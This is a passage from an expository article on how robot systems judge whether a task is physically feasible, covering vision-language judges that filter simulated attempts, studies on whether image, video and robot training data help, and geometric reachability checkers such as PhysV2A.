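An engineer can also use a judge only to choose which attempts a policy should imitate. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* to improve a vision-language-action model on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and wiping marks off a whiteboard. They trained a video model to simulate the robot and used it to generate 500 attempts per type of task in each round. A judge picked out the successes, and the policy learned to imitate them together with real successes that people had labeled.

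The judge was a vision-language model that the team had lightly fine-tuned on labeled attempts. When they asked it for a plain "yes" or "no" on 40 attempts that they had labeled by hand, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this greatly reduced the number of false positives.

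A stricter threshold also rejects some real successes, but that matters little when a simulator can generate more attempts. If a stricter judge in the mug example credited 60% of successes, 10% of lower-shelf attempts and 1% of other failures, real successes would make up 62% of the accepted attempts instead of 35%. If the engineer used the verdicts as a reward, the break-even point would fall from 44% to 17%.

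Average success rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds. A policy that imitated only the real successes, without any simulated ones, reached 75.2%. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy without the 0.8 threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

Selection is safer than optimizing against the score because the judge evaluates a fixed batch of attempts. The policy may imitate some failures that the judge wrongly accepted, but it can't try variations until one scores higher. This advantage shrinks when an engineer repeats the selection many times. The table continues the mug example with the original judge, assuming the policy exactly reproduces each batch of accepted attempts.

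| | Successes | Lower shelf | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| After one round | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| After two rounds | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| After three rounds | 85% | 15% | Under 1% |

The lower-shelf failures triple in the first round, while success rises sevenfold. The failures decline later because this judge credits successes more than twice as often as these failures. If it credited both equally, the failures would end up at two thirds of all attempts, because the policy started with twice as many of them as successes. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the policy can copy a success as easily as a plausible failure. The break-even calculation used the opposite assumption, that only the lower shelf was easy to master, and a real robot will usually fall between the two.

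When attempts are simulated, the video itself can be wrong. When Guo and colleagues trained their video model only on expert demonstrations, it showed a success in 11 of 20 short clips where the real robot had failed. After they trained it on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it showed a false success in 1 of 20. A stricter threshold can't catch this error, because the judge is right that the video shows a success.

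## Does training on images, video and robot experience close the gap?

A stricter threshold changes which of a model's judgments an engineer accepts, but not how the model makes them. An engineer could instead train the model on information that text leaves out. Images and video show how objects look and move, recordings from robots show what a particular body did, and failed attempts show what doesn't work.

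It is hard to tell how much each kind of training data helps, because newer models usually differ from older ones in size and training text as well as in images. The most useful experiments therefore add one kind of data to a model's training and compare the result with the same model trained without it.

### The same questions, with and without pictures in training

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) ran an early comparison of this kind on two vision-language models. VideoBERT had learned from cooking videos and their transcribed speech, and VisualBERT from captioned photographs. For each one, they trained another model of the same size on the same text alone. They then tested all four on PIQA's household tips, without pictures, using classifiers trained on the models' internal states. Guessing would score 50%.

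| Classifier | VideoBERT, text only | VideoBERT, with video | VisualBERT, text only | VisualBERT, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 57.9% | 58.5% | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Small network | 59.0% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Last layer of the model also trained | 62.4% | 63.7% | 58.6% | 61.7% |

The pictures helped in five of the six comparisons, by 3 points at most. VideoBERT gained more from the cooking speech than from the video. Training on the speech alone raised scores by 1 to 2.4 points over the original BERT, while adding the video changed them by −0.4 to 1.3 points. PIQA mostly isn't about cooking, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

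These models are tiny by current standards, but later ones show a similar pattern. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 four-option questions about the senses, again without pictures. One question is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People answered 86% correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69%. Four of the vision-language models were built from text-only models that were also tested.

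| Text-only model | Its score | Score of the vision-language model built on it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | 41.6% | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | 63.9% | 1.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models have no clear advantage. All four improved, but by only 2.3 points on average. Making the model larger helped much more. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2, which was not trained on images, scored 47.8% with 7 billion parameters and 62.3% with 72 billion, a gain of 14.5 points.

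Training on similar questions also helped at least one model more than pictures did. GPT-4o mini went from 58.2% to 79.3% after fine-tuning on part of the question set, while the Qwen2 models hardly improved. Some of GPT-4o mini's gain probably came from learning how the annotators thought, since it reached 100% on questions about color attributes, where people scored only 66%.

Larger effects appear when researchers compare models that differ in more than whether they trained on images. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 concepts. The models were least like people on ratings that involve movement. According to The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images, were significantly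 closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. But GPT-4 is also newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the images.

One argument suggests that training on images should bring only small gains on written questions. The philosophical essay *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a text-only model trained on a multimodal model's data, with all the images spelled out in words. If the text-only model were powerful enough, it should do as well as the multimodal one on text tasks, because both would have received the same information. On this view, pictures help to the extent that they contain facts nobody wrote down. The PIQA tip about the egg yolk depends on how far a bottle's sides give when squeezed, which the captioned photographs that most vision-language models learn from don't show.

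Training on images may still change how a model handles space. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers removed one direction, associated with vision and language, from models' internal states and tested the models on text-only tasks. The models got worse at navigation problems but not at logic problems. This suggests that they use something learned from images when they read about space. It doesn't show that they can judge whether a robot arm will reach a shelf, and Yang and colleagues found that vision-language models were still weakest on questions about shapes and positions.

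A model given video when it answers may not use it either. In *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), models saw examples of objects that broke the usual laws of physics and had to predict what would happen next. They did worse when the examples contained only video than when the video came with text, and larger models got worse by more. The researchers conclude that most of the models' ability to learn the altered physics came from language.

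Training on pictures has narrowed the gap in written physical judgment by a few points, and the first two studies clearly separate that effect from the effect of model size.

### Mixing robot data into training

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues at Google (2023) trained a model partly on robot recordings. It joined the language model PaLM to a vision network, for a total of 562 billion parameters. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model wrote the next step of a plan, and separate policies carried it out. About 9% of its training data came from robots, and the rest was mostly images and text from the web.

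Some of the robot data trained PaLM-E to answer directly whether a named skill was possible in the scene shown in an image. Its answers were more accurate than those from a threshold on value functions trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of estimate SayCan had used for picking up objects. PaLM-E could therefore do in one network what SayCan had done with two separate scores. However, its answers applied to the skills and robots in its training data, and the questions named a skill without describing the robot's body.

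Driess and colleagues also tested whether robot data damaged the model's other abilities. After the mixed training, a version with 12 billion parameters had lost 87% of its performance on tests of writing text, while the largest version had lost about 4%. The comparison varies model size and keeps the data fixed, so it shows that a large model can train on robot data and still write text almost as well, but it doesn't measure how much the robot data improved the model's physical judgment.

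In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) had the model write movements as text. The model receives a camera image and an instruction and outputs a string of eight whole numbers. One number indicates whether to end the attempt, six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and one sets how far the gripper closes. Because the movements are text, the researchers could train the model on a mix of robot recordings and web data in the same way.

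With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier policy trained only on robot recordings. RT-2 could also use knowledge that wasn't in the robot data. When asked which object in view could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock and moved to pick it up. Older text models failed to distinguish this kind of improvised use from nonsense.

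RT-1 had about 35 million parameters and RT-2 had billions, so the jump from 32% to 62% can't be attributed to web data alone. The team also compared versions of the same size. Those that kept training on web data alongside the robot data did better in unfamiliar situations than those that switched to robot data only, and versions that started with no web training did very badly. This comparison isolates the effect of web data fairly well. But it doesn't show whether robot data helps a model judge feasibility, because the team was testing what web knowledge adds to a robot.

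Brohan and colleagues report that web data helped RT-2 apply familiar movements to new objects but gave the robot no new movements. A person who reads about wiping a table can usually try it, but training RT-2 on more text about wiping would still leave its arm with only the movements in its robot recordings.

On the narrow question of what one body can do, robot data has therefore changed where failures occur more than it has closed the gap. A policy trained on a one-armed robot's recordings is unlikely to try a two-handed movement, because its training data contains none. But it has no way to refuse a task. If someone asks for one outside its skills, it still outputs an eight-number action, so the failure happens when the robot moves instead of during planning.

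### Models sold for embodied reasoning

Current systems often separate planning from movement again. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a line of vision-language models that plan and leave the movements to a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines their specialty, embodied reasoning, as connecting objects and spatial concepts to the real world and applying that in robotics. The next report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), extends the term to intuitive physics, causality and affordances, and presents Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the company's best model for it. The evidence comes from a mix of academic benchmarks that the company selected.

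ER 1.5 did less well in an outside test. *RoboReward* ranked models on how well they grade finished attempts, and ER 1.5 came behind an open model that had no special training for robots. Such grading is only one part of embodied reasoning, and the models differ in size and age, so the ranking is weak evidence about what the extra training did.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model places video frames in the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They don't specify how many of the test videos include setbacks. In videos without setbacks, a model could score well using elapsed time alone. They also report 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

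*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test included in the release, ASIMOV-Agentic, that comes closer to measuring feasibility. It measures, among other things, whether a model can predict that a task is possible and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure. These are the right things to measure, and a developer that both builds the test and trains the model should welcome someone else running it.

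None of these results isolates the effect of the robot-related training. Google DeepMind trained ER 2 on the Gemini 3.5 training sets plus "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks", according to its model card. The model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the charts compare it with ER 1.6 and other companies' models. A comparison with plain Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same feasibility questions would show what the additional datasets contributed.

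Other developers make similar claims. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) uses a benchmark with separate questions about whether an action is possible and which next action is most plausible, a distinction that most physical-commonsense tests don't make. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) says its model reasons about "local physical feasibility" and supports this with selected examples. A survey of the field, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), lists more than a dozen such models and treats them as candidates that researchers must still show to be useful in a complete robot system. That seems the right standard, because a planner's benchmark score can improve without the robot completing more tasks.

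### Practice in a simulator

Robot recordings are expensive, so some researchers have language models learn from simulated houses. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected experience in VirtualHome, the simulator where GPT-3's plans had sounded right but mostly failed to run. A search program tried sequences of actions until it found one that achieved a goal, such as setting a table. An agent also wandered about and moved things at random.

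The team turned these records into written exercises. The model had to write the plan for a goal, name the activity that a series of actions amounted to, count the objects in a place, or work out where an object had ended up after several moves. To keep the model from forgetting its general knowledge, they added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error on the exercises + λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

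Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter before this training, θᵢ is its value now, Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter matters for ordinary text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the parameters that matter a lot close to their old values while leaving the others free to change.

The trained models improved on their earlier scores by an average of 64% across 18 test tasks. Each model was compared with itself, so size can't explain the gain. Some models with 6 billion parameters or fewer matched or beat ChatGPT. But the models had learned the rules of a text world, and many of the tests used the same kind of household and written format as the exercises.

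*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to related tasks. Cognitive scientists believe people need to act in an environment to learn how it works, and the experiment was based on the idea that models might too. The researchers trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the models could act and see the result, and compared this with ordinary training on labeled examples. The models got better at the task they practiced but didn't reliably improve at related tasks, even ones that looked similar and had the same physical principles. This was true whether or not they had learned by acting in the environment.

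This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will learn general physics from practice, but less so for an engineer who needs it to judge one robot doing one job, since practice on that job did help.

### What failed attempts add

Recordings of successes alone don't show whether a robot can't do a task or has never tried it. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's records contain 200 successful lifts, all of objects under 400 grams. The gripper might be unable to hold anything heavier, or nobody might have asked it to. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so more training on them can't show which is right. Now suppose the records also include ten attempts at 800 grams, all failures. If the gripper could lift that weight four times in five, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The failures are therefore strong evidence that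 the gripper can't reliably lift 800 grams, which more recordings of light lifts could not provide.

SayCan's score for picking up objects came from reinforcement learning, which records failed attempts as well as successful ones. Language models are rarely trained on failed attempts, because most robot recordings show successes.

The same survey notes that developers have started to train models on data that includes execution feedback, changes of goal and recovery from failure. The evidence on what this achieves is mixed. Training on artificial failures made *RoboReward*'s small model more accurate overall, but not on real failures. Training on real failures helped both GVL and the video model by Guo and colleagues. The specialized failure detectors in *FailBench*, however, did worse than the models they were built from.

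These results are consistent with each other if failures teach a model about the circumstances in which they happened. The video model was trained on failures of the same policy it had to simulate, while the detectors were tested on robots and tasks from many other sources. Failure data therefore seems to narrow the gap for one robot at one set of tasks. This improvement is probably an effect of the data, since several of the comparisons hold model size fixed. However, none of them varies how closely the training failures match the test.

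### Leaving reach to geometry

An engineer can also have a program calculate part of the judgment. PhysVLM drew the robot's reach into a picture but still depended on a vision-language model to read it correctly. *PhysV2A* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does not use the model for that decision.

Their system gives a robot arm a video of an object being moved, which may show a person's hand or may be generated. The video shows where the object should go, but nothing in it depends on the arm. The system works as follows:

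1. A vision program recovers the object's position and orientation in each frame.
2. Another program examines the real object with a depth camera and proposes 50 ways to grip it.
3. For each grip, the system calculates the path that the gripper would have to follow to move the object as in the video.
4. It discards every path that the arm can't follow and ranks the rest.
5. A vision-language model marks which parts of the motion matter for the task.
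6. The system adjusts the best path to make it easier for the arm, within limits set by those marks.

The third step uses the assumption that the object doesn't shift in the gripper. If Tₜ is the object's pose (its position and orientation) at frame t and G is the gripper's pose at the moment of gripping, then

gripper pose at frame t = Tₜ × T₀⁻¹ × G

The last two factors together describe the gripper's position relative to the object, and this position stays the same throughout the motion. A change of grip therefore changes the gripper's whole path. For example, standing a book up may require the wrist to turn past its limit if the gripper holds one edge, but may be easy if it holds the opposite edge.

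In representative runs of four tasks, such as shelving a book and putting a peg in a hole, most of the 200 proposed grips failed the checks.

| Check | Grips left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the grip program | 200 |
| The arm can reach the first pose | 61 |
| The arm can reach the last pose | 49 |
| The arm can follow the whole path | 22 |
| The path also avoids positions where the arm barely controls its motion | 16 |

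The vision-language model never decides whether the arm can reach anything. In step 5, it gives each of the six components of the motion (three directions and three rotations) a value s between 0.1 and 1 for each phase of the task. The system may then shift the path along that component by at most

10 millimeters × (1 − s), or 5 degrees × (1 − s) for a rotation

If the model gives the height of a peg above its hole a value of 1, the system can't change that height. If the model gives the sideways position during the carry a value of 0.3, the system can shift it by up to 7 millimeters. A model that has learned from human descriptions should be reasonably good at judging which parts of a motion matter, because that depends on the task. The model's values matched the consensus of two human annotators on 85% of entries, and the annotators matched each other on 87%.

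Huang and colleagues tried each version of the system 80 times on a real arm.

| Version | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Use the grip that scored highest, with no checks | 45 |
| Check only that the arm can follow the path | 51 |
| Add checks on reach, joint limits and smoothness | 60 |
| Also adjust the path, without the vision-language model's limits | 64 |
| Adjust the path within those limits | 71 |

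The geometric checks account for 15 of the 26 additional successes. The vision-language model's limits on adjustments account for seven, apparently because unlimited adjustments moved the object away from its target position. Adjustments shifted the path by 12.8 millimeters without the limits and 5.1 with them. Every version used the same arm, cameras and proposed grips, so the gains come from the added parts.

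With no checks, the robot succeeded in more than half its attempts (the first row of that table), although only 16 of 200 grips passed every check in the representative runs. The checks may reject many grips that would have worked, or the highest-scoring grips may pass more often than the others.

### What a checker costs, and how it fails

None of the experiments covered here tests a trained judge and a geometric checker on the same tasks, so the two can be compared only by their requirements and the kinds of errors they make.

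| | Training the model on more experience | A separate checker like *PhysV2A* |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Many recordings and a lot of computing | An exact model of the arm, a depth camera and the object's motion |
| For a new robot | New recordings | The new robot's specification and a fresh calculation of its reach |
| Can cover | Anything the recordings show, including slips and spills | Only what someone has written a check for |
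| Typical failure | A confident answer in an unfamiliar situation | Approval of an action that fails for an unchecked reason |
| Finding the cause | Hard, because one network does everything | Easier, because the program records which check failed |

Adapting a model to a new robot may be starting to take less time and data. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's smallest model for controlling robots can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This is the developer's claim, and it concerns carrying out tasks, not predicting which ones will fail. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, says that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

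The checker in *PhysV2A* doesn't test for collisions, so it could approve a path through an open cupboard door. It has no information about weight or friction, and it assumes that the grip holds. Most of the remaining failures came from uncertain grips and inaccurate final placement, which an engineer could only catch with touch sensors or a camera running during the attempt. The checker also doesn't verify its inputs, so if the vision program puts the book three centimeters too far to the left, every later calculation will carry that error.

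Some engineers already add more checks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, lists a pouring system that validates the details of a language model's request, then tests whether the arm can perform the standard pouring motion. Another system blocks actions that break rules about the order of events and prompts the model for a replacement. Such checks are harder to add to a network that turns images directly into movements. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a safety dataset, notes that an unsafe output from such a network can directly become a physical action.

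Developers can also combine the two approaches. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 can call any function that a developer defines, which could include a reachability calculator. The answer about reach would then be as accurate as the calculation, provided that the model calls the calculator and acts on the result. Running the calculation automatically on every proposed action would remove the need for the model to call it.
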